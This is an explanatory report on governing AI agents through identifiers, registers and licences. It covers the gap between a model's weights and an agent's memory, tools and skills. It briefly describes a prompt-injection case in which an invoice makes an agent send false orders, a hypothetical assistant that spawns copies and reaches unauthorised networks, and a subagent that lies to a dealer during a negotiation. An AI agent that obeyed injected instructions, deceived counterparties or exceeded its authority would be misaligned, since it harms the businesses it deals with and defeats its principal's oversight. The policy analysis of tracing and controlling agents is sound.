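# Regulating AI agents instead of AI models: identifiers, registration and licences

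## What an AI agent is, and what a law about models leaves out

An AI agent is a running system that uses one or more AI models, with instructions, memory and tools, to plan and take actions for someone. Agents compare products and buy them, write and run software, answer customers and pay bills, often with nobody approving each step. Several laws on advanced AI attach their duties to the model, the part of the agent that a developer trains. Some legal scholars, computer scientists and legislators want rules for the running agent instead. One idea is an agent identifier, a code or credential that shows which agent took an action. Another is registration, entry in an official record as a condition of operating lawfully. A licence goes further, because an authority grants it for a kind of work only after checking fitness, and can withdraw it. Other proposals would make the agent itself, or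 a legal entity built around it, legally answerable.

Much of the interest in regulating agents instead of models comes from the fact that an agent can become more capable without any change to the model inside it.

### The parts of an agent

A bakery owner might use an agent to pay suppliers. Each morning the agent reads the new invoices, compares them with the delivery notes, pays those that match and writes to the suppliers about the rest. The owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The software company that sells the service is the provider. The flour mill that receives the money is a counterparty, meaning any person, business or system the agent deals with.

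The agent is built around a model, which is a trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, define the model and determine how it responds to an input. The provider probably did not train the model but rents access to it from a large developer, as many other firms do. On its own, the model turns an input into an output. It cannot open the bakery's mailbox or carry anything over from one morning's invoices to the next.

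The rest is software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that connects a language model to its environment by giving it tools, managing its files and running its scripts. A tool is a separate piece of software that the agent can call on, such as the bank's payment service. Memory is what the agent stores as it works and reads back later, such as a note that the mill always bills for pallets and refunds them a week afterwards. *SkillsBench* defines a stored skill as a reusable package of files for a class of tasks, containing written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The bakery's agent might have one for tax returns. Memory and skills are both stored outside the model's weights, so the provider, the owner or the agent itself can add to them without retraining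 the model.

An instance is one run of an AI system, such as a single session or deployed copy. The bakery's agent and a law firm's agent may use identical weights and still be separate instances, with different histories, tools and memories. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the numbered processes on a computer, each a running copy of a program. They argue that two instances of the same agent may justify different treatment because they can have different users and behave differently.

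A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. On a busy morning the bakery's agent might start five, one for each supplier, and all five could be gone by noon. This makes agents hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary household in 2030 that lets its assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults another company's model, while a cluster of small open-source agents probes the nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which AI approved the connection. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen. The story is invented, but the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, already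 advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents. Anyone can check whether two sets of weights are the same by comparing the numbers, but there is no equally clear way to tell where one agent ends and another begins, which is a difficulty for any law that applies to agents.

### What a law can attach to

A law's unit of regulation is the thing its duties apply to. In the bakery's case there are at least five candidates. A law could regulate the model, requiring the developer to test it or report on it. It could regulate the assembled system, the product that the provider builds from model, harness and tools and sells to every customer (EU law has separate categories for models and systems). It could regulate the agent as it runs for this one bakery, with this bakery's memory and bank access. Or it could leave the technology aside and regulate a company, whatever that company builds, or a use, such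 as moving other people's money.

Governments first regulated AI through its uses. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recounts that before late 2022, most AI systems were narrow products used by identifiable businesses. If a lender used AI to score credit applications, for example, governments could regulate the lending. General-purpose models disrupted this approach because nobody can list their uses in advance or predict their capabilities from their design. Hadfield compares them to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the products that run on it.

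California's Senate Bill 53 is a model-based law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect in 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has the full text under *California SB 53* (2025). The act covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

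The duties fall on the company that trained the model. Whenever it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments for each model. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

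The act covers some of what agents do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a developer may test its model with tools and memory attached. But the bakery's provider has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under SB 53, however powerful an agent it assembles. The trigger for a new report is also narrow. A large developer's own framework sets out how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", and no provision of the act treats a customer's memory file or skill library as a modification.

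California may soon go further. In November 2026 the administration recommended baseline standards set by the state, independent testing through training, development and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. They would bring much closer scrutiny, but the announcement is still mainly about testing models and shutting them down. Checks during deployment might detect some of what agents acquire in use, depending on how legislators write the rules.

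### Same weights, different abilities

The weight-scope gap is the difference between what a law covering only a model's weights reveals and what the running agent can do with its memory, tools and skills. Researchers can measure the gap, at least on test problems, by keeping the weights fixed and changing everything else.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, did this for memory. They gave models a long series of problems and let them keep notes from one problem to the next. Each step had two parts:

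answer = Gen(problem, notes)

new notes = Cur(notes, problem, answer)

Gen (for "generator") and Cur (for "curator") were the same model under different instructions. As curator, the model reread its answer, kept methods that looked sound and threw out ones that had failed. Nobody told it which answers were right. In another version, the model also looked up the three most similar earlier problems and revised its notes before answering.

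That second version produced the most striking result, on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers arithmetically to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt. With fuller instructions, which included writing and running Python code, but with its notes kept empty, it solved 19%. With the notes it solved 99%. Early in the series the model wrote a short program that tries every combination, which it saved and reused from then on. The run with empty notes shows that better instructions and code account for 9 points of the rise, and memory for the other 80.

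Results for other models and tasks were more mixed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% on the same puzzles, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method. Its score rose from 23% to 50% on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Smaller models gained little on any task, because they got too few answers right to fill their notes with anything useful.

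A fair objection to reading much into the 99% is that GPT-4o wrote the program itself, so the ability was already in the weights and a thorough examiner could have found it by asking for a program. This seems right for the Game of 24, and it suggests that part of the weight-scope gap comes from not testing models hard enough. The objection is weaker when the agent's files contain expertise that came from somewhere else.

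Stored skills are often of this sort. Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks in eight fields and ran each one with and without skills supplied by human contributors, checking for success automatically. They rejected any skill that gave away the solution to a particular task, and the task instructions did not specify which skill to use. Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, one by only 4.1 points and another by 25.7. On the cybersecurity tasks, of which there were only seven, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

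A law with a threshold on training computation could cover a larger model and exempt a smaller one that performs better when given skills. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed 44.7% of the tasks with skills, while the larger, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 26.9% without them in the same harness. On these tasks, a folder of files mattered more than the difference in size. The harness also affected the results. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of tasks in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 53.1% in another, OpenHands.

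In *SkillsBench*, agents that had to write their own skills before starting did between 8.1 and 11.5 points worse than agents with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

By October 2026 a more gradual method had succeeded. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent study the records of failed attempts, revise the skill, try it again and submit each revision to a separate reviewer. The agent followed a skill for improving skills, which it had improved by the same procedure. It ran on the same model as the agent doing the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, so the gains did not come from a stronger model's knowledge. On 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, the pass rate reached 60.7% with the revised skills, compared with 56.4% with skills written by people. Without the step in which the agent improves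 its own procedure, the pass rate was 55.9%.

These are benchmark results, and everyday gains are probably smaller. The agent in *Skill∞* could measure each revision against automatically scored trials, which are unavailable for a good deal of ordinary work. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially once agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the right skills, and then to pick them out from among distracting ones. There is little doubt that the weight-scope gap exists, but its size depends on the model, the harness and the field, so no single figure describes it. None of these experiments changed the model's weights or added to the training computation that SB 53 counts.

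### Tracing, stopping and knowing

Giving an agent a legal identity could serve at least three purposes, and a scheme that achieves one may not help with the others.

Tracing means connecting an action to a person. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, meaning that a court can find a human principal for everything an AI does. Chan and colleagues compare it to number plates, which link a car to a driver through a registry. The identity need not be public, as long as the authorities can get it when they need it.

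Stopping an agent requires some point of control. Hadfield describes one in her proposal for registering advanced models. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid before using it, so suspending the registration would work as an off-switch. The same mechanism could in principle apply to agents, although an agent with copies on several companies' machines is harder to switch off than one that runs in a single place.

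Registration also doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what the agent can do. Under Hadfield's proposal, developers would disclose what they know about a model's capabilities and risks, including the results of tests they have already run, but would not have to run new tests or meet any standard. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates for agents, in which the issuer would vouch for such things as the tools an instance can use and how much autonomy it has. The issuer could revoke a certificate.

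The weight-scope gap mainly affects this last purpose. Suppose the bakery's agent gains a skill for negotiating credit. The owner is still its principal, and the bank can still block its payments, but last month's description of what the agent can do is now wrong. Even a perfect system for tracing agents would not correct that description.

So we can ask of every proposal for regulating agents what is registered, who is responsible for it, and which changes to the agent require a new registration. SB 53, a law about models, has no register, but it requires a published report on each frontier model. The company that trained the model is responsible for it. A new report is required when that company deploys a new model, or an old one that it considers substantially modified. The bakery's agent could add to its notes and skills for years without either of those things happening.

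## Identifiers for individual running AI systems

The lightest way to regulate an agent is to give it an identifier, which requires no test or permission. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed the idea in three papers with different co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of information about where agents are working, what they are doing and for whom. It suggests attaching identifiers to agents' actions, monitoring agents live and keeping logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) works out what an identifier should contain and who should see it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) combines identifiers with certificates and links to legal identities.

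### One identifier per instance

*IDs for AI Systems* compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number. A tail number belongs to one aircraft, so a regulator can use it to look up that aircraft's repairs and incidents, and facts that apply to every aircraft of its type.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and a bakery's AI agent obeys them, an attack called prompt injection. The agent begins to flood a flour mill with false orders. If the mill knew only which model the agent used, it would have to block every customer whose agent uses that model, or none of them. If the running agent had its own identifier, the mill could block that agent alone and tell the provider which one to shut down. Cancelling the agent's password for the mill's website would also stop the orders, but the agent could carry on at other suppliers, which couldn't tell that it was the same one.

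The papers define an instance differently. In *IDs for AI Systems*, an instance corresponds to an initial user and a context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), so it is roughly a chat session. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this leaves out memory. If the bakery's agent starts a new session each morning and reads its notes from the day before, it would arguably be a new instance every day, and its record of complaints would start afresh unless the provider linked the sessions. The 2025 paper counts history, tools and memory as parts of the instance. That fits the bakery's agent better, but it doesn't settle whether adding a tool or deleting the notes produces a new instance.

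### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

Hashes and version tags identify an agent's software but don't distinguish between agents running the same software. Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute a hash of them, a short string that changes if any weight changes. Developers also label each release with a version tag.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, explain in formal terms why neither will do. They require two things of an identifier: every agent in a given setting, such as a trading platform, must have a value for it, and no two agents may have the same value. They call an attribute *a* a partial identifier if at least one of its values, *v*, belongs to more than one agent *x*:

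|{x : value(a, x) = v}| > 1

The hash of a model's weights and its version tag are partial identifiers because all agents built on the same release share them. Either one can narrow a search to the agents that use a certain model, but thousands of businesses, from bakeries to law firms, may run such agents. Neither identifier can show which of two agents with the same model placed an order. A hash can also reveal that a provider has secretly swapped one model for another.

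Ramil and colleagues use cryptography to give each agent a unique identifier. Each agent has a secret key and a matching public key, and its software derives the identifier from the public key. The agent proves that it owns the identifier by signing a message with the secret key. The identifier stays unique as long as nobody copies the secret key along with the agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity* that hundreds of copies running at once can share a single credential, in which case it too identifies only a group.

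### What the identifier carries

*IDs for AI Systems* defines an ID as a container with two parts. The first is an identifier, a string with the form *system:instance*. The text before the colon is the same for every customer of a product, and the text after it is unique to one instance. The second part of the ID consists of attributes, meaning any information that might help someone who deals with the agent. The ID can include these directly or link to them.

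The possible attributes range from past incidents and test results to the agent's instructions and external memory. But the basic version that the authors suggest for providers has only three: a system card (a document in which a developer describes a system and reports how it performed in tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of related instances.

*Visibility into AI Agents* has a longer list, called an agent card, which could include the agent's goal, its tools, its permissions, how long it will run and how easily a person can oversee it. The card could also include evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but as information about the underlying system. The bakery's suppliers could therefore read how the product did in the developer's tests, but they would not learn what this particular agent can do after a year of collecting notes and skills.

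The related IDs track subagents. When an agent starts another, the new instance gets its own ID with a link to its "ancestor", and the ancestor's ID can list its "descendants". Investigators who catch a subagent making a scam phone call could follow the links back to the agent that started it, and from there to the user. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the household with the slow internet connection, such links could have tied the seventeen copies to the original assistant. They would not have helped with the small open-source agents unless whoever ran those agents had chosen to give them IDs. Users can also break the chain on purpose, for example by copying one instance's inputs into a new one by hand.

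*IDs for AI Systems* also has rules on when an ID should change. Changing the underlying model or fine-tuning it calls for a new system identifier. If a user regenerates an answer and the conversation splits in two, each branch gets its own instance identifier. If a user reopens a saved session, the paper tentatively suggests keeping the old identifier, because the earlier history still matters. The paper gives no rule for a new tool or stored skill, so an agent could acquire one without its ID changing.

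### A purchase and a complaint

Suppose the provider of the bakery's agent has adopted this scheme, and the owner asks the agent to buy a used dough mixer for less than $8,000. The provider runs the agent on its own machines, so it can issue the ID. The owner can hover over an icon to open the ID and see the system card and a list of past incidents with the product.

The agent starts a subagent to bargain with a dealer. The subagent's ID goes to the dealer's website with every message. The dealer learns from the ID which product the subagent is, which company runs it and what has gone wrong with it before. The dealer doesn't learn the owner's name, because the provider can restrict such details to certain parties, such as government authorities. A cautious dealer might also look for a certificate from an auditor who has checked the subagent's history for prompt injections. The auditor would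 have to read the whole history, which the authors recognise as a privacy problem.

When the subagent pays, its ID goes to the bank, which already knows the owner as an account holder. Under the proposal, the bank would pass the ID on to the dealer, so that both sides of the transaction have a record of it.

A month later the dealer discovers that the subagent invented a rival offer to get a discount. The subagent no longer exists, but the dealer still has its ID and sends it to the provider with a complaint. The provider follows the link to the main agent and looks up the bakery's account. If the dealer sues, a court may be able to order the provider to disclose the name. The provider can add the incident to its database, where the next dealer will find it.

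In this example, the subagent lied because the owner had installed a negotiating skill a week before the purchase, and the skill's instructions recommended bluffing. The provider might discover this from its logs, but the ID does not include it, so the dealer could not have learned it by checking the ID before the sale.

The scheme is fairly good at tracing if everyone involved keeps records. Even then, its advantage may be modest. According to the paper's own example of scam calls, the police could probably trace the subagents through internet addresses, and IDs might only save time.

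### Who would ask for one

A user gains little by volunteering an ID to strangers, so most of the pressure to use IDs would have to come from others. *IDs for AI Systems* expects it to come from governments, online services, and people and businesses that deal with other people's agents. To help investigate fraud, governments could require banks to obtain an agent's ID before the agent makes a large payment. (Later proposals would make checking IDs a general legal duty.) Online services want to keep out agents that malfunction or send spam, so they could limit requests from agents without IDs, or let agents with IDs skip the CAPTCHA puzzles that many websites use to block bots.

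The authors base their approach on HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. No central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and it gradually became normal. An assistant could similarly warn its user about an agent that has no ID. For now, the authors recommend only limited experiments in areas where agents can do real damage, such as moving money or contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. These areas seem a sensible place to start, since banks and telephone companies have their own reasons to want the information.

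### Theft, targeting, privacy and non-adoption

The three papers warn that someone might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. An innocent user could then be blamed for a stranger's spam or cyberattack. The papers mainly propose technical safeguards: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic tie between the ID and each of the agent's outputs. They also say that everyone who can see an ID should be able to find out if it has been compromised, and that investigators should never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

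IDs could also make agents easier to attack. If records of an agent's activity leak, criminals can see which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit, and plant prompt injections there. Advertisers and political campaigns might try to influence particular agents in order to reach their users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, offers less of a solution to these problems and lists how to design IDs that limit such abuse as a topic for research.

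An agent's activities can reveal a good deal about its user even if its ID contains no name. The papers propose showing each party only the information it needs, collecting more only where the risk is higher, and perhaps leaving names with a trusted intermediary that discloses them for good reason. These measures would help protect users' privacy, but a government could still force a provider to hand over its records.

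Another problem is that too few people may adopt the scheme. An ID is useless if nobody recognises it, and people who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue one. If banks and shops required IDs anyway, these users might have to switch to a large provider, which would give such companies more power. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests free, automatic certification modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that certifies websites. This would help adoption, but an ID that anyone can get automatically reveals little about who is behind the agent unless the issuer also checks their identity.

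A genuine ID can also contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. Certificates have been unreliable before. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### Standards in 2026

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. It cited cost, the difficulty of fitting the schemes into existing systems, and the risk of tampering. A year later, there is more activity but still no general standard.

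In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper covers how organisations should identify and control agents that have access to their systems, and outlines a project to adapt existing identity management methods. This is narrower than Chan's proposal, which is largely about dealings between strangers. Galluzzo's (2026) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them and is still inviting comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*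 (the centre now writes "SI" where the paper had "AI").

Companies are going ahead without waiting for NIST. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found several standards that cover part of the problem. The most mature is SPIFFE, which gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking, for example, which software package it came from. OAuth, the protocol that lets an app use someone's account without their password, can record that a person has authorised one agent, but it has no standard way to follow that authorisation through a chain of subagents. Under Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name and skills, but the operator writes the card and no outsider has to confirm it. A more ambitious draft, called AIMS, would combine existing standards and tie each agent to an owner, but its security section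 was still a placeholder in April 2026.

In practice, agents often have no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys.

The survey identifies five gaps. Current technology cannot prove that an agent is acting on its principal's intentions rather than an attacker's. After three or four handovers between agents, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action. A valid credential does not guarantee that only one instance is using it. Many organisations set rules for agents that they do not monitor, and strict rules may drive employees to use unapproved agents secretly. Finally, researchers still need to measure the overhead of constantly checking large numbers of agents.

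Requiring an identifier to prove an agent's intentions sets a high bar, since a passport doesn't prove what its holder intends either. The survey more usefully observes that existing standards authenticate the "container" and not the "content". They can confirm that a message comes from a certain program, but not which instructions that program is following.

### Memory, tools and tested capability

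Some proposals would record an agent's tools or test results, but none requires a record of what is in its memory. No standard already in use requires anyone to test the running agent.

| Scheme | Memory | Tools | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | The type of memory system | Yes | For the underlying system only |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Possible, but not in the basic version | Not listed | For the system, through its card |
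| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Only whether the agent deletes sensitive information | Yes, by certificate | Suggested, but with no settled method |
| Ramil and colleagues | Not listed | Not listed separately | A benchmark score, which may be missing or withheld |
| A2A Agent Card | No | Skills as the operator describes them | No |
| SPIFFE | No | No | No |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* comes closest to covering the weight-scope gap. One certificate it proposes would describe an agent's capabilities after any changes made since training, which could include new tools and skills. Someone would probably have to analyse a log of the agent's behaviour to issue it, and there is no established way to do this without exposing the user's private business. The certificate could also go out of date as the agent keeps working, and the paper leaves open when the issuer should revoke it.

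## Registration that other parties must check before dealing with an agent

Under the identifier schemes that Chan and his co-authors describe, banks and websites mostly decide for themselves whether to ask for an agent's ID. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI governance, instead proposes a public register of agents and a law requiring anyone who transacts with an agent to check first that its registration is valid.

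### Someone to sue

Hadfield's argument begins with lawsuits against companies. A company has to register before it can do business, and its entry gives the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf. Someone who sues the company therefore doesn't need to track down its shareholders or the manager who gave the order. Without registration, contracts would be hard to enforce and strangers would be reluctant to trade.

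Other parties have no such registration to check before dealing with an AI agent. Hadfield borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might hire a market research firm, sign supply contracts, arrange a warehouse and take on staff. If it then fails to pay a supplier, the obvious person to sue is the user, but the supplier may not know who that is. Hadfield's *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc* (2024) gives the example of a customer whose deposit vanishes, and that customer would have the same difficulty.

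In mid-2025 the problem was still mostly hypothetical, because agents such as OpenAI's Operator made the user enter a name and card details for each purchase. But developers were already trying to build agents that could act for days without the user.

A legislature that requires registration must still decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. It might make the user strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, or it might choose the developer of the underlying model. It might even let people sue the agent itself as a legal person. Hadfield argues that all of these rules need a public record, because otherwise a claimant can't find the party the law holds responsible.

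### One register for models and another for agents

The register of agents would be separate from Hadfield's register of frontier models, which she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. She says the model register would give the government what the political scientist James Scott called "legibility". States imposed surnames and mapped landholdings partly because they could not tax what they had no record of. Similarly, she argues, a government can't sensibly regulate models if most of the knowledge about them stays inside a few companies. The three proposed an initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because public knowledge ended there. They did not claim that the danger began at that point.

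| | Register of frontier models | Register of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shows the government what developers are building | Shows courts and counterparties whom to hold responsible |
| Contents | Computation and data used in training, number of weights, tests done, known capabilities and risks | The agent's identity, the party responsible for it and an address for legal papers |
| Who can see it | The government only | The public |
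| Who must check it | Commercial buyers of the model or its services | Anyone who transacts with the agent |

Neither register would do much to close the weight-scope gap, because neither would record the notes and skills that the bakery's agent has picked up. Hadfield thinks governments will very likely set rules on what agents may do and how developers must train them, and an agent that broke these rules could lose its registration. She does not say which changes to an agent would require a new registration.

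### What revocation does

The duty to check resembles duties that businesses already have. Employers must confirm that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and banks must confirm that a company exists before opening an account for it. Both face penalties if they don't.

Suppose the bakery's agent is on the register, with the owner named as the responsible party. When the agent orders flour, the mill's software looks up the entry before accepting the order, and the bank looks it up before paying. Then a court finds that the agent has been lying to dealers, and the registrar revokes its registration. The next time the agent orders flour, the lookup fails, so the mill has to refuse the order and the bank has to refuse payment. The agent is still running and can still write emails, but it can't buy anything, so the bakery has little use for it.

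Hadfield calls this an off-switch, as with models, but here it stops the agent from trading. Its main attraction is that the state doesn't have to find the agent or the computer it runs on, because every business the agent approaches helps to enforce the decision. The lookup would have to be automatic and fast. For models, Hadfield suggests that software might check the registration every time a customer's program calls the model.

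Agents are easy to copy, which weakens registration. The bakery's owner could start an identical agent and register it under a new number the same afternoon. Revocation would therefore need to apply to the owner as well as the agent, much as a court can ban someone from running companies. If the fault lay in the model, the government could suspend the model's registration, and every provider that buys access to it would have to stop using it. But if the fault lay in a skill that hundreds of agents had installed, neither register would list the skill, and the registrar would have to find those agents one at a time.

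### Why the threat has to reach a person

Hadfield expects the risk of revocation to encourage good training and lawful conduct. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives reasons to think this risk would influence the people behind an agent much more than the agent itself. The paper draws on principal-agent theory, the economics of relying on someone whose interests differ from yours and whose work you can't fully observe. It also draws on the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others.

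Someone who uses an AI agent faces many of the same problems as someone who hires a bookkeeper. The bookkeeper knows more than the employer about how the work is going. The instructions don't cover every case, so the bookkeeper has to interpret them. The bookkeeper might act selfishly, or pass the work to somebody the employer has never met.

The law requires human agents to tell their principal important facts that they know. They can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. These rules are hard to apply to software because researchers can't reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", and it is unclear whether a subagent should report to the owner or only to the agent that started it.

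Employers can also use incentives, supervision and punishment, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents. A share of the profits won't motivate an agent unless its developer has made it value money, and then it would have a reason to put its own finances before its owner's. Incentives also won't fix incompetence, which is why many agents do harm. People can't keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed, and a second AI that watches the first may have the same faults. It is also unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter a program.

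Kolt recommends more visibility into agents and new liability rules, and argues that agents should serve interests beyond those of their users. Visibility may be easier to achieve than new liability rules, since software can automatically record its work in far more detail than an employee could. Kolt points to the identifiers, live monitoring and logs that Chan and colleagues proposed, and to proposals for giving outside auditors more access to models.

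Under ordinary agency law, a business might avoid liability by leaving its AI agent unsupervised, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it doesn't closely control. Kolt suggests basing liability instead on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. When the bakery's agent lied because of a negotiating skill, this test would point to the owner who installed the skill, and perhaps to the provider that allowed it, before the model's developer. Liability can take account of a change to an agent even if no register has recorded it.

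Courts usually limit liability for negligence to foreseeable harm. Kolt questions whether this limit suits agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) are more confident in the existing rule, arguing in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Since there are now published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, a business can't excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable. Their reading seems better, at least for businesses that knowingly give an agent access to money.

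Desai and Riedl (2026) reject starting from rules for human agents and imposing them on software. They argue that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of the concerns, perhaps with stronger discipline than the law could impose on a person. Their main example is client-server architecture, in which one program makes a request and another, often on someone else's machine, decides whether to grant it. Hadfield's mechanism fits this design quite well, because the mill's server can refuse the order without having to give the agent a motive to behave.

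### Rewards for registering, and records of authority

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a voluntary register with three tiers and rewards for registering. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent, which, according to Blycha and colleagues, covers its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its level of autonomy. In return, the deployer gets legal protections modelled on a company's limited liability, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. For full registration, the deployer must also post a surety bond (a guarantee that can pay claims) and adopt a contract for resolving disputes that both lawyers and software can read.

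Werbach hopes that these records will help insurers to price the risks of agents, so that the system can sustain itself without government mandates. Limited liability might well attract established businesses, which have assets to protect, but it is worth much less to a fraudster who expects never to be found. It could also leave victims worse off if the bond is too small to cover their losses.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more demanding system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would tie each registered agent to an identified legal person and to documents that define the agent's authority. Ideally, the person would register the agent when creating it, in a "Genesis Contract" that records who made it and under what authority. The documents would be partly in a form that software can apply, and a program called a legal interlock would check each important action against them before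 the agent takes it. If the bakery's documents limited purchases to $5,000, the interlock would block an order for an $8,000 dough mixer or refer it to the owner. The seller's interlock would run its own check. Each subagent would have its own entry beneath the main agent's, and no more authority than the agent that started it.

This covers more than Hadfield's register, from which the dealer could learn whom to sue but not whether the agent had permission to spend $8,000. The architecture also partly covers changes to the agent, at least for military systems. Their register entries would record whether the model's state is fixed, and an unauthorised update through learning in the field could lead to revocation. But a spending limit, which restricts what an agent may do, reveals little about what it has become able to do. The paper also still lists empirical validation as an open question,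 and governments would depend on whoever maintains the technical protocols, currently one company, Nooriam.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a looser scheme, which came from a workshop that Hadfield hosted with the Center for AI Safety in August 2026. A third party runs the register, and each agent has a pseudonymous number that the registry can trace to a responsible person. An optional profile could list the models the agent uses, any evaluations of the models or the agent, and the limits of the agent's authority. The register has to work for agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

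The workshop's scheme is easier to start because it needs no new law and lets counterparties decide how much to check. But revocation is effective only if checks are mandatory. Otherwise, an agent that has lost its registration can keep buying from sellers who ignore the register. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for riskier activities, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Making checks mandatory only for these activities might be a workable compromise.

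### Where the check can fail

A counterparty can check an agent's registration only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. An agent that fills in web forms and pays with its owner's card can look like a human customer. To detect such agents, a shop would have to make all its customers prove they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues recognise would inconvenience people.

Both sides may also knowingly skip the check. Two firms whose agents have traded without trouble for years gain little from a lookup, and neither is likely to report the other for skipping it. They might instead join a private register with its own rules. Hadfield accepts that private registers can manage relations among their members, but they do little to protect outsiders. If two members' agents arranged to dump waste on a neighbour's land, the neighbour would need a public record to find out whom to sue.

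Some counterparties will break the law, as some employers do. American employers have had to check workers' documents since 1986, yet millions of people work there without authorisation. Checking an agent should be easier, because software can do it instantly and keep proof that it did. Banks and large online shops would probably comply, as they have licences and reputations to lose. Small sellers and private individuals are harder to police. Hadfield's proposed duty to check models applies only to commercial buyers, but she proposes no similar exemption for people who deal with agents, so someone selling an old bicycle online might break the law by not looking up the agent buying it.

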